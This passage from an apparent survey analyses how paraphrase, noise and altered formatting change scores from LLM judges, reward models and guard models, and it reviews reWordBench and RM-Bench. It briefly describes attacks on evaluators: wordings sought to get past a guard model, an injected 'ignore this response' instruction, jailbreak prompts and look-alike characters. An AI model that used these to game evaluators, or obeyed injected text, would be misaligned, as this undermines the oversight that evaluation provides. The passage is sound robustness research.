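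A writer would drop the apology, keep "I cannot" and replace the rest, which takes seven edits. The shortest sequence takes six, but no writer would revise the text that way. It keeps only the opening "I", and one version of it turns "cannot" into "unsafe". Dividing the change in score by the number of edits also makes evaluators look more robust on long texts. If a paraphrase of a paragraph needs sixty word edits, a drop in the score from 1 to 0 is only 0.017 per edit.

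The pair may not be a true paraphrase. Pinneri and Louizos call the sentences semantically equivalent, but the first is a refusal with no reason given, while the second implies that the conversation is unsafe. The example still counts against the guard model, because the model's task is to rate only the safety of the response, and both responses are harmless. It would be weaker evidence against an evaluator that graded accuracy, because that evaluator could correctly score the second response lower for implying that an innocent question is unsafe.

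### The selective gap

A useful distance should put paraphrases closer to the original than changes of meaning. Koomullil (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, gives a way to test this for one text at a time. Let R_inv be the largest embedding shift that any meaning-preserving edit in the test causes, and R_sig the smallest shift that any meaning-changing edit causes. The selective gap is

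R_sig − R_inv.

Koomullil squares both shifts before subtracting, which changes the size of the gap but not its sign. If the gap is positive, some cut-off separates all the paraphrases in the test from all the changes of meaning. If it is negative, at least one change of meaning is closer to the original than one of the paraphrases, so no cut-off can separate the two groups. Testing more edits can lower the gap but not raise it.

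A negative gap also means that a low Lipschitz constant can be a defect. Suppose that inserting "not" should lower a 0-to-1 accuracy score by 0.6 but shifts the embedding by only 0.15. The evaluator then needs L to be at least 0.6/0.15 = 4. With L = 1, it could lower the score by at most 0.15, so it would necessarily underreact to the reversal. But if a faithful paraphrase shifts the embedding by 0.30, making the gap −0.15, L = 4 allows the paraphrase's score to move by 1.2, which is more than the whole scale.

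Now suppose a better distance puts every paraphrase within 0.10 and every reversal at 0.40 or more, a gap of 0.30. L = 1.5 is then enough to allow the drop of 0.6, and it limits the change for paraphrases to 0.15. In general, if the closest change of meaning should move the score by D, then L must be at least D/R_sig. The limit for paraphrases is then at least D · R_inv/R_sig, which is greater than D when the gap is negative.

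Koomullil measured the gap on 209 short questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, with 25 paraphrases and 15 changes of meaning for each. The gap was positive for 30% of the questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and for 20% with an open model. The kind of edit made a large difference. OpenAI's model separated the paraphrases from the changes of meaning for 97% of questions when the paraphrases changed only details such as spacing, capitals and punctuation, and the changes of meaning swapped one named entity for another. It separated them for 45% when the paraphrases restructured the question and the changes of meaning altered one attribute, such as a date.

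Koomullil repeated the test on 64 paragraphs of about 110 tokens, and the gap was positive for all of them with OpenAI's model and for 63 with the open one. This is hard to reconcile with *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026), which found that negation and other alterations had less effect on the embeddings of longer texts, as one would expect when a single word changes among a hundred. The median squared gap in the paragraphs was 0.39, so in a typical paragraph even the mildest change of meaning lowered the cosine similarity to about 0.8 or less, a very large shift for one altered detail. A language model wrote the edits, and each may have changed more of the paragraph than its label suggests. Until someone repeats the test with edits of known size, it would be unwise to assume that embeddings work well on long texts such as essays.

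In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose measuring language models' behavior as movement in an embedding space. They require the mapping from text to embedding to satisfy its own Lipschitz condition, so that small changes in the text produce only small changes in the embedding. They exclude code, arithmetic and formal logic, where changing + to − can change the meaning completely. This exclusion may be too narrow, because adding "not" can have much the same effect in ordinary prose.

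### Asking a model whether the meaning is the same

A language model can compare two texts and answer yes or no to whether they are equivalent. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, uses such verdicts to check an IBM service that makes one controlled change to a text at a time. Its catalog of 68 changes includes typos, altered layout and full paraphrases. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model, compared 313 pairs of original and altered texts, and Tran recorded the normalized edit distance for each pair. The distance matters because a verdict of equivalence shows little when two texts are almost identical. Rewrites by a language model had a median distance of 0.52, so they changed much of the text.

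The judge found the same meaning in every pair where the service had changed only formatting or padding, and in 74% of pairs with changes to individual words. The average across all the changes that should preserve meaning was 67%. As a negative control, Tran included changes that alter the content, such as hidden instructions added to the text, and the judge found the same meaning in only 15% of those pairs.

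The control doesn't show that the judge would catch a subtle change, because an added instruction is cruder than an added "not". The judge approved a pair that matches "What is the capital of France" with a rewrite beginning "Why did the capital of France", which looks like a different question. The test also used only six source texts. Tran preferred edit distance to embedding similarity as a companion measure because embedding similarity tracked the verdicts too closely (a correlation of 0.57) to add much. Tran calls edit distance nearly independent of the verdicts, but their correlation of −0.37 is moderate, and a judge that was partly reacting to the amount of rewording would produce a similar one.

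A model can also grade similarity on a scale, which gives a distance instead of a verdict. Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, had seven language models compare Wikipedia passages with copies in which one sentence had been altered by inserting "not", changing a name, or swapping "and" and "or". All seven gave the lowest average similarity scores to negation and the highest to the swapped conjunctions. They are better than the embedding models in this respect, but their scores aren't on a common scale. For a single sentence and its negation, the average similarity was 18 out of 100 with GPT-4o and Gemma 4, and 52 with GPT-5.6 Sol. Converted to distances, these are 0.82 and 0.48, so the choice of model alone would change a Lipschitz ratio by a factor of 1.7.

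The scores also depended on things other than the altered sentence. When one sentence in a passage of 15 to 19 was negated, GPT-5.6 Sol gave 99% of pairs a similarity score of 90 or more, while GPT-4o scored 16% that high. Most models gave higher scores when the surrounding sentences came from an unrelated article. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 deducted up to 5 or 6 points more for a change in the first half of a passage than in the second. Gemma's average score for negation was 81 with the main prompt, 91 without the descriptions of the score bands, and 64 with a rubric that put more weight on equivalence.

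One of Aksoy and colleagues' prompts failed a basic requirement for a distance measure, which is that a text should be at distance zero from itself. The researchers had Gemma break each passage into subject-relation-object facts, and a program counted the exact matches. Gemma often extracted different facts from the same passage each time, so identical passages got an average similarity of 58. The researchers discovered this only because they had included identical pairs as a check. Their main experiment shows that the models react to an inserted "not", but it contains no paraphrases, so it doesn't show whether the models would give a faithful rewrite a high score.

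### Asking people

Researchers check the other three methods against human judgement. They often have several people rate each pair of texts and average the ratings. In the Semantic Textual Similarity Benchmark (STS-B), a widely used collection of sentence pairs, three people rate each pair from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent).

People also overlook changes that fit their surroundings, an effect called "semantic illusions" in research that Aksoy and colleagues cite. In one experiment, listeners could at first miss that an inanimate object had replaced a story's main character. Annotators also disagree about borderline cases, and Chen and colleagues found that added elaboration was one of them.

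Whether annotators judge two texts to be equivalent also depends on what they are asked. Pinneri and Louizos checked by hand a list of refusals with the same communicative goal, which includes "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" and a refusal in a pirate's voice. These share a purpose, but few people would say they share a meaning. For an experiment on evaluators, the most useful question to ask annotators is whether the two texts deserve the same score on the criterion being graded. Annotators could then accept the pirate refusal as equivalent in a test of safety but reject it in a test of tone.

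### When models certify the test

Checking paraphrases by hand is slow, so researchers often use models both to write and to approve them. Pinneri and Louizos used the same small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, for both jobs. They tested it as a checker on 1,379 pairs from STS-B, counting pairs that humans rated 4 or higher as equivalent. The model approved 301 pairs, but 108 of those were rated below 4, so its precision was 64%. Precision exceeded 90% only when they kept just the approvals to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.98, and those included at most 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

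The 64% may understate how many of the approved paraphrases in the paper's own data are faithful. Only about a quarter of the STS-B pairs were equivalent, and a model told to paraphrase will do better than that. If 80% of its paraphrases were faithful and the checker made errors at the same rates, about 96% of the approved ones would be faithful. On the other hand, many STS-B pairs are only loosely related and easy to reject, while a failed paraphrase is usually a near miss, which is harder to reject. One of the paper's examples of an unstable score pairs "Don't let anyone in." with "Prevent any unauthorized access." The first sentence excludes everyone, but the second allows people with permission, so a guard model could reasonably score them differently.

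A checker's mistakes can make the evaluator under test appear more or less robust than it is. Suppose the checker approves a "paraphrase" that has lost the word "may". A judge that correctly lowers its score appears unstable, while one that misses the change in meaning, as the checker did, appears robust. For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 approved pairs differ in meaning. A judge that flips on 27 of the 900 true paraphrases and on 60 of the other 100 pairs has a measured flip rate of 8.7%, although its rate on true paraphrases is 3%. A worse judge that also flips on 27 true paraphrases but misses all 100 changes in meaning has a measured rate of 2.7%.

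A checker that is the same model as the judge, or a close relative, is more likely to make the same mistakes. It may also reject paraphrases that the judge would have scored wrongly, which would remove the hardest cases from the test. Koomullil reduces this risk with a panel of three models from different developers, although GPT-5 wrote the edits and GPT-5-mini was on the panel. The panel members agreed closely, with a Cohen's κ of at least 0.887 for every pair (κ measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). This suggests that careless errors were rare, but it can't rule out mistakes that all three models make.

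A checker can also do well on its developers' examples but badly on other people's. Frias tried replacing embedding similarity with a model trained to tell whether one sentence follows from another. On the project's own pairs, the model ranked a faithful rewrite above a changed one 83% of the time. On pairs from a separate writing session, it did so 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. A checker therefore needs testing on pairs that someone else wrote, including reversals that change one word and faithful rewrites that change nearly every word. People should also read a random sample of the pairs it approves. In the example with 1,000 pairs, a sample of 200 would contain about 20 false paraphrases, enough to show that the judge's 2.7% flip rate was misleading.

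## Measuring how much the scores change

After checking the paraphrases and scoring every version, researchers summarize the results with a few statistics. The common ones measure different things, so an evaluator can look steady on one and unsteady on another.

### The common statistics

Let sᵢ be the score of text i, sᵢ′ the score of its paraphrase and n the number of texts. The mean absolute change is

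(1/n) Σ |sᵢ′ − sᵢ|.

The mean absolute change measures how far scores move on average, in points. The mean signed change uses the same formula without the absolute-value bars and shows whether paraphrases tend to score higher or lower than the originals. If half the scores rise by a point and half fall by a point, the mean signed change is 0 and the mean absolute change is 1.

Some studies use percentages instead. *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (Agarwal, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which tests evaluators that score image captions, uses the median of 100 × (sᵢ′ − sᵢ)/sᵢ. Percentages would be misleading for a reward model, because only the differences between its rewards are meaningful. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 would count as 100%, but an equal rise from 3.1 to 3.2 would count as 3%.

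When each text has several versions, researchers can measure the spread within the set. If text i has v versions with scores sᵢⱼ and an average score of s̄ᵢ, the standard deviation is

√( Σⱼ (sᵢⱼ − s̄ᵢ)² / (v − 1) ),

which they then average over the texts. It shows how much a score depends on which version the writer happened to submit, and it doesn't treat any version as the original.

The flip rate is the share of items whose label or preference changes when the text is reworded. It depends heavily on how many texts score close to the cut-off, so the same evaluator can have a low flip rate on clear cases and a high one on borderline cases.

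The correlation between the scores before and after rewording is

r = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sᵢ′ − s̄′) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (sᵢ′ − s̄′)² ),

where s̄ and s̄′ are the two averages. It shows whether the texts that scored well before still score well compared with the others. It also depends on how varied the texts are. Suppose rewording moves each score up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the original scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, the correlation will be about 0.93. If the texts are more alike and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.5, it will be about 0.45, although rewording moves the scores just as much.

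For reward models, Wu and colleagues report the drop in ranking accuracy,

A(original pairs) − A(reworded pairs),

where A is the share of pairs in which the better response gets the higher score. It shows how much worse the evaluator becomes at picking the better response, so it requires someone to have decided which response is better. Flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a reward model ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly. After rewording, it gets 10 of those wrong and 5 of the other 10 right. Its accuracy has dropped by 5 points, but 15 of its preferences have flipped.

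### Three scores that each fall by a point

Suppose a judge gives three essays scores of 8, 6 and 4, and gives their paraphrases 7, 5 and 3. The mean absolute change is 1 point. The correlation between the two sets of scores is 1 and the ranking stays the same, because every score fell by the same amount. If the pass mark is 6, the middle essay now fails, so one of the three pass/fail verdicts changes.

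A second judge also gives the original texts 8, 6 and 4, but gives the paraphrases 7, 7 and 5. Its mean absolute change is again 1 point, but the other statistics are quite different.

| | Paraphrases score 7, 5, 3 | Paraphrases score 7, 7, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change | 1 | 1 |
| Mean signed change | −1 | +0.33 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.87 |
| Order of the essays | unchanged | top two now tie |
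| Verdicts flipped (pass mark 6) | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The first judge could still be used to rank the essays, provided that every essay had been reworded. If only some writers had used a paraphrasing tool, each of them would lose a point relative to the others. The second judge could still be used for pass or fail decisions on these three essays, but not to identify the best one.

More elaborate statistics can also miss a uniform shift. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, reword a judge's instructions and estimate each item's underlying quality from all the resulting grades. They measure how much quality varies among items with the same grade, and compare this variation across wordings. If one wording made the judge a full point harsher on every item, and no item was already at the bottom of the scale, the same items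 would still share a grade and the statistic would show perfect consistency.

### Why flip rates are hard to compare

Studies define the flip rate in different ways. Suppose a judge compares the same two responses ten times, choosing A eight times and B twice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* uses the share of trials that differ from the most common verdict, which is 20%. *Pinned and Still Unstable* uses the share of pairs of runs that disagree, which is 36% (8 × 2 = 16 of the 45 pairs). That paper also reports the share of items on which the verdict ever changed, and this item would count as one of them.

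Pinneri and Louizos count a response as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases changes the label. If each paraphrase has an independent chance q of flipping the label, the chance that at least one of v paraphrases does so is

1 − (1 − q)ᵛ.

With q = 5%, this rate is 5% for one paraphrase, 23% for five, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty. The evaluator is equally sensitive in all four cases, so these rates cannot be compared directly between studies that used different numbers of paraphrases.

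The formula also can't convert one study's rate into another's, because real flips aren't independent. A response that scores close to the cut-off may flip for half of its paraphrases, while one far from the cut-off never flips. If 10% of responses are close and the other 90% are far, the average chance per paraphrase is still 5%, but ten paraphrases flip only about 10% of responses, instead of the 40% expected if flips were independent.

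Researchers who have the individual results can compare the two studies fairly by reducing both to the same number of paraphrases. If f of a response's v paraphrases flipped its label, the chance that a random selection of u of them includes at least one flip is 1 − C(v − f, u)/C(v, u), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 2 flips among 10 paraphrases, a selection of 5 includes a flip 78% of the time. The average flip rate per paraphrase is a simpler measure that doesn't grow with the number tried.

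Flip rates also depend on how common each label is. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the example of two raters who both use the same label 95% of the time. Even if they choose at random, they agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of items. A guard model that randomly labeled 95% of responses safe would have a flip rate of only 9.5%. Haldar and Hockenmaier therefore prefer Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. With these labels, a flip rate of 5% gives an alpha of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

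### Noise between identical runs

Run-to-run noise arises partly because language models usually pick each token at random, weighted by probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable token, but some noise remains. *Pinned and Still Unstable* ran four judges at temperature 0 and found that 0.13% to 9.7% of run pairs disagreed, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The paper suggests that rounding differences on shared servers are one cause, but didn't test this.

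The noise tends to be concentrated in a few items. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, the paper's main judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a flip rate of 4.9% overall and about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed, so all of the noise came from about an eighth of the items.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* studied repeated judging in more depth on a smaller set of 29 tasks, each with two responses. Two OpenAI judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and scored each response 50 times from 1 to 10. At the default temperature of 1, an average of 13.6% of comparisons on each task went against the judge's most common verdict. The paper's results for each question imply that two runs would disagree about 18% of the time. The paper concludes that only about one in seven verdicts would change on a rerun, but this overlooks cases where the first run was the unusual one.

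Here too the average hides large differences between items. On 14 of the tasks the flip rate averaged 2.9%, and on the other 15 it averaged 23.6%. It reached 56% on one reasoning task, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie. (The paper's summary and its detailed tables disagree about how many questions had no flips at all, but its average rates are consistent with the tables.)

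The 13.6% flip rate is probably higher than it would be in most evaluations. The study deliberately paired responses of similar quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4. It also randomized which response came first, so the 50 inputs were not identical. In this design, a judge that always preferred the first response would have a flip rate near 50% even with no run-to-run noise. At temperature 0, the rates fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The paper attributes the remaining flips to the servers, but if the order still varied, a preference for one position could explain some of them. Both judges are also old models from the same company.

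The separate scores were noisy too. Repeated scores of the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, and noise accounted for 44.7% of the variance across all scores. That share would be smaller for texts that varied more in quality, because larger quality differences would increase the total variance.

### Separating noise from wording

Noise of this size is easily mistaken for an effect of wording. If two scores of the same text each have a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.6, they differ by about 0.68 points on average. A study that scored each original and each paraphrase once could therefore report a mean absolute change of 0.68 even if wording had no effect on the judge.

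The remedy is to submit each version k times. Let σ_w² be the variance that wording causes among the paraphrases of a text, and σ_n² the variance among repeated runs on a single paraphrase. After the researcher averages the k scores for each paraphrase, the expected variance between these averages is

σ_w² + σ_n²/k.

The repeated runs provide an estimate of σ_n², so the researcher can subtract σ_n²/k and keep an estimate of σ_w².

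Suppose a judge scores three paraphrases of an essay four times each. The first gets 8, 7, 8 and 7, the second 7, 6, 7 and 6, and the third 7, 8, 6 and 7. Their averages are 7.5, 6.5 and 7.0, which have a variance of 0.25. Some of that variance is noise from run to run. The variances within the three sets of repeats are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.67, or 0.44 on average, so noise adds 0.44/4 = 0.11 to the variance of the averages. Subtracting it leaves 0.14 for wording, a standard deviation of about 0.37 points. With a single run per paraphrase, the expected standard deviation of the scores would have been about 0.76, roughly twice as large, because it would have included the noise. A dozen scores is far too few for a reliable estimate, and the subtraction can give a negative number in samples this small, so a real study needs to pool many texts.

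Without repeated runs of the same wording, no calculation can separate the effect of rewording from random variation between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures how rewording affects models' answers to test questions, used one run per item and wording, so it treats its estimate of the wording effect as an upper bound.

Flip rates need the same comparison with identical repeats. For example, Bellibatlu and colleagues subtract a judge's agreement with itself on identical repeats from its agreement across wordings. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the majority verdict over 20 trials changed in 5 of 20 cases when the judges' instruction was reworded. The paper attributes this to wording, but it gives no matching figure for two batches of 20 trials with the same instruction. If a judge chooses one response 55% of the time and the other 45%, two such batches will have opposite majorities by chance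 about 29% of the time.

Caching can make the baseline noise look smaller than it is. Some services store the answer to a request and return it when the identical request arrives again. A paraphrase is a new request, so it gets a fresh answer, and random variation in the score then looks like an effect of wording. *Pinned and Still Unstable* did not try to prevent caching and treats its noise figures as lower bounds. It suggests adding a short, meaningless string to each request to force a fresh answer.

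The analysis also depends on what the experimenter reworded. Each graded text has its own paraphrases, but a reworded instruction applies to every text, so researchers can separate a shift that affects all the scores from changes that differ between texts. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, does this with a statistical model. For one judge at a fixed temperature, a simplified version gives the variance of the average score as

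σ_t²/N + σ_v²/V + σ_tv²/(NV) + σ_n²/(NVR),

where N is the number of texts, V the number of instruction wordings and R the number of repeats. The four variances come from differences between texts, shifts that a wording causes in every score, changes that a wording causes in particular texts, and noise. More repeats reduce only the last term, and more texts leave σ_v²/V untouched. A study with a single instruction can therefore produce a very precise average that another wording would have moved.

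Messing tested three judges on 141 responses from a safety benchmark. Noise was large for individual ratings but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average. The shift that each wording caused across all judges also contributed less than 0.5%. Shifts that differed from judge to judge contributed 12.4%, so wording did affect the scores, but its effects partly cancelled out when Messing averaged over the judges.

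Noise should be measured on the same quantity as the wording effect. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) found that changing the structure of the judge's prompt moved its overall agreement score by more than 5 percentage points, while changing the temperature moved it by at most 0.6 points over 3,771 records. Both figures describe the overall score, so noise is unlikely to explain the effect of prompt structure. But the 0.6-point figure is a poor guide to how much single records change, because their changes can cancel out in the total. The effect of prompt structure also varied when the researchers tried another judge with responses from another model, so the result is not general even if it isn't noise.

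### Average and worst-case change

All of these statistics can describe either an average or a worst case. For a text x and a set P of acceptable paraphrases, the average change is the mean of |s(x′) − s(x)| over paraphrases x′ drawn from P, and the worst-case change is the largest value over P. The average suits a teacher who wants to know how much an ordinary student's mark depends on phrasing. The worst case matters when someone is looking for the wording that scores best, such as a user trying to get past a guard model. Training against a reward model has a similar effect.

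A random sample can estimate the average change, but it gives only a lower bound on the worst case, just as the largest sampled Lipschitz ratio is only a lower bound on L. Suppose one paraphrase in a thousand flips a guard model's label. A random sample of 100 will miss all such paraphrases about 90% of the time. If none of the 100 flips the label, the researcher can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3% of paraphrases from that source would. Even so, an attacker may be able to try thousands of wordings and needs only one of them to flip the label.

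Even the 3% applies only to paraphrases from the same source. A language model asked to paraphrase tends to produce common, fluent wordings, and may almost never produce an unusual one that changes the score a lot, however many samples the researcher takes. Wu and colleagues designed their changes by hand, without targeting a particular reward model, and they expect that changes learned by attacking a specific model would do more damage. A targeted search can raise the lower bound on the largest possible change. Ruling out a larger change would require a proof or a check of every allowed rewording, and nobody can list every paraphrase of an essay.

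Noise can also make a harmless paraphrase look damaging. Suppose wording has no effect on a judge whose repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.6. If it scores twenty paraphrases once each, the lowest score will be about 1.1 points below the average by chance alone. Researchers who pick out the lowest-scoring paraphrase should score it several more times and use only the new scores to measure the drop.

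## Experiments on reward models and guard models

Reward models and guard models are simpler to test than most prompted judges because they usually output a score without generating any text first. With no random token sampling, their scores vary little between runs, so if a score changes after a text is reworded, the rewording almost certainly caused it. The change alone doesn't show whether the rewording kept the meaning, or how often people or chatbots would produce such a rewording in practice.

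### Paraphrasing both responses in a pair

Wu and colleagues built reWordBench from RewardBench, a 2024 benchmark of 2,985 items that each pair a better and a worse response to the same request. They altered the items in 28 ways. Nine of the changes are controlled, meaning they follow a fixed template, such as adding quotation marks. Ten are naturalistic and imitate changes that occur in real text, such as paraphrasing, translation and typos. The other nine apply only to code, mathematics or safety items.

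The experiments covered seven classifier reward models, which score each response separately, and three generative ones, which read both responses and indicate the better one. The generative models' choices were determined by comparing the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B" instead of sampling an answer. All ten models were near the top of the RewardBench leaderboards on December 2, 2024, so they are now nearly two years old.

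For the paraphrase test, an open model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, reworded the request and both responses, with instructions to maintain the style and keep the meaning completely unchanged. The test left out mathematics and code. The table gives results for six of the classifiers and one generative model, Skywork-Critic, on the paraphrases and three other changes. The typos replace one letter in 30% of words with a neighboring letter on the keyboard, and the filler is a string such as "and true is true" repeated five times. Drops in ranking accuracy are in percentage points, and a negative number is a gain.

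| Reward model (billions of parameters) | Accuracy before paraphrasing | Drop: paraphrase | Drop: typos | Drop: one word deleted | Drop: filler added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM (3) | 90% | 14 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama version (8) | 91% | 16 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| URM (8) | 85% | 11 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| QRM (8) | 75% | 10 | −6 | −1 | −13 |
| InternLM2 (20) | 88% | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Skywork-Reward, Gemma version (27) | 83% | 15 | 17 | 4 | 5 |
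| Skywork-Critic (70) | 92% | 10 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of all seven models by 8 to 16 points. The Llama version of Skywork-Reward ranked 25% of pairs wrongly after paraphrasing, up from 9%. Larger size did little to prevent the drop, since the 70-billion-parameter model lost more accuracy than the 20-billion-parameter one.

Paraphrasing also reduced the performance of six of the seven models more than typos did, although most readers would find the paraphrased text much easier to read than text with typos. One possible explanation is that typos leave intact most of the phrases a model has learned to reward, while a paraphrase replaces them. This would fit Wu and colleagues' suspicion that high scores on RewardBench come partly from overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data that don't carry over to other text.

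Some of the drop may be due to the paraphraser. If the worse response in a pair was worse mainly because it was clumsily written, a fluent paraphrase would make the two responses nearly equal, and the original label would no longer mean much. Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample of the paraphrases by hand. But they also tried back-translation, which uses different software to translate a text from English to Spanish and back five times, and the same seven models lost between 5 and 15 points. This similar result makes it less likely that something specific to Llama's paraphrases explains the drop, though repeated translation can also distort meaning. Because both methods also altered the user's request, the figures don't show how much of the drop came from rewording the responses.

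### Harsher changes

Some of the other changes lowered accuracy far more, but they are weak evidence of how ordinary rewording affects the models. One replaces Latin letters with identical-looking characters from other alphabets, so the model receives different character codes. This lowered Skywork-Critic's accuracy from 92% to 59%. Such characters might come from a faulty scan or from someone trying to fool the model, but writers rarely produce them when they rephrase a sentence.

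The effect of added text depended on its content. Adding a random web address or Twitter handle lowered accuracy by at most about 2 points in all ten models. When the experimenters placed the better response above the request, with an instruction to ignore that response, URM's accuracy fell from 87% to 44%. Jailbreak prompts, which tell a chatbot to disregard its safety rules, varied widely in their effects. One lowered the accuracy of a generative model called Self-taught Evaluator from 91% to 8% on safety items, perhaps because the model followed the instructions it was supposed to be evaluating. Skywork-Critic's accuracy fell from 92% to 89% on the same test.

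Reward models can learn to rely on formatting that has nothing to do with quality. In RewardBench's mathematics items, every correct solution puts its final answer in a box, and every wrong solution puts its answer under a heading that reads "Answer". A model could therefore rank the pairs correctly from the box alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats and left the mathematics unchanged, the accuracy of the Llama version of Skywork-Reward fell from over 95% to 73%. It would have fallen to nearly 0% if the model had relied only on the box, so the model was also using the content. InternLM2's accuracy barely changed.

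For 18 of the 28 changes, the classifier with the highest accuracy on the original items was no longer the best of the seven. This count exaggerates the effect, because four of the classifiers had accuracies of 91% or 92% on the full set, and a difference of one point can change which is best. But a developer who picks the top model from the leaderboard may still be picking one that is less accurate than another on reworded text.

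### Shifts that cancel out

Rewording both responses in a pair can change their rewards a lot without changing ranking accuracy, because a shift that both share cancels out, as it did for the essays that each lost a point. The shift can change the ranking if only one response has the unfavorable wording. For example, a good response that leads a bad one by 0.5 will rank below it if rewording lowers the good response's reward by a point and leaves the bad one's unchanged.

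Two of the coding tests show this. In one, Wu and colleagues added the comment "# bad" to every line of both programs, and the Llama version of Skywork-Reward still ranked 93% of the pairs correctly. In the other, they added "# bad" to the lines of the correct program and "# good" to the lines of the wrong one, and accuracy fell to 22%. Comments don't affect what a program does, yet they changed the rewards enough to reverse most of the rankings, which the first test didn't reveal because both programs had the same comment. Skywork-Critic showed the same pattern, with 99% accuracy when the comments were the same and 42% when they differed.

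Programmers rarely label correct code "bad", but responses to the same request often differ in phrasing. When developers use a reward model to pick the best of 64 chatbot responses, for example, some responses will happen to use wording that raises their scores. The paraphrase results may understate this problem, because the same paraphraser rewrote both responses in each pair and probably made their wording more alike.

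Wu and colleagues also converted the rewards to a scale from 0 to 1 and found that even some alterations that hardly affected the rankings changed the rewards a lot. They warn that such changes could make training unstable when another model learns from the rewards. When the mathematics formats were swapped, correct solutions lost a lot of reward and wrong ones gained some, as one would expect if the models had learned to reward the box.

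Converting rewards with the function σ affects how large a change looks. A rise from 0 to 1 becomes a rise from 0.50 to 0.73, but a rise from 5 to 6 becomes one from 0.993 to 0.998. A response with a very high reward could therefore lose a full point and barely change on the converted scale. The order of any two responses is the same on both scales.

### Polish against correctness

In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave the two responses in a pair different styles, so that a reward model's preference for one style would not cancel out when the responses were compared. They illustrate the problem with the rewards that an earlier version of URM gave three answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. A correct answer, which said that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, got 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its reward by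 only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a vague clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its reward by 0.19, to 4.66, which was higher than the correct answer's reward.

The benchmark has about 1,300 requests in four domains: chat, safety, mathematics and code. For most of them, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response. This keeps a reward model from succeeding by recognizing a stronger model's style, as it can in benchmarks that pair a strong model's response with a weak model's. GPT-4o also wrote each response in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists.

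Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per request. Liu and colleagues sort them by which response has the more elaborate style:

- In the three easy comparisons, the correct response is more elaborate.
- In the three normal comparisons, both responses have the same style.
- In the three hard comparisons, the incorrect response is more elaborate.

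A reward model that judged only correctness would be about equally accurate on all three groups, while one that judged only style would score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones. Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models, and even a leading one, a Skywork-Reward model, was right on only 46.6% of the hard comparisons, below the 50% expected from guessing. Its average over all nine comparisons was about 70%, so the average alone would not show that it preferred an elaborate wrong answer to a plain right one more than half the time.

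The three styles differ in more than wording, though. GPT-4o made the short versions by summarizing the detailed ones, and in the chat domain the average correct response shrank from 351 tokens to 40. A longer response can contain useful information that the summary omits, so rewarding length may be partly reasonable, although length shouldn't outweigh a factual error. The plain text and Markdown versions were supposed to have the same content, but correct responses in the safety domain averaged 172 tokens in plain text and 385 in Markdown, a larger difference than formatting symbols would normally account for. GPT-4o probably cut some content when it removed the formatting. RM-Bench is therefore better evidence that reward models overvalue length and polish than that they react to a change in wording alone.

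### Newer reward models

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, found the same weakness in reward models they trained themselves. As an unmodified baseline for their work on reducing style bias, they trained Gemma 2 9B, an open model from 2024, on a public set of about 75,000 preference pairs. Over five training runs, the baseline's average accuracy was 87.6% on the easy comparisons, 70.6% on the normal ones and 42.4% on the hard ones.

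Accuracy on hard comparisons rose only slightly with model size, from 41.5% with 2 billion parameters to 44.3% with 27 billion, when both models were trained on the same data. This suggests that the training data is a large part of the problem. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which the longer response was preferred in 56% to 63% of pairs across several public datasets, and this mild tendency became a strong link between length and reward in models trained on such data.

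The overall figure of 42.4% combines very different results. In hard comparisons, the 9-billion-parameter model was right 96.9% of the time when the correct response was to refuse a harmful request, but only 21.4% of the time in mathematics. A refusal and a set of harmful instructions differ greatly in content, so the reward model can score them far apart, and extra length or formatting seldom reverses their order. Two solutions to the same mathematics problem may differ in a single step. If the error barely affects the scores, style determines which solution scores higher. The normal comparisons support this explanation, because the model was also more accurate there on refusals (98.6%) than on mathematics (60.6%).

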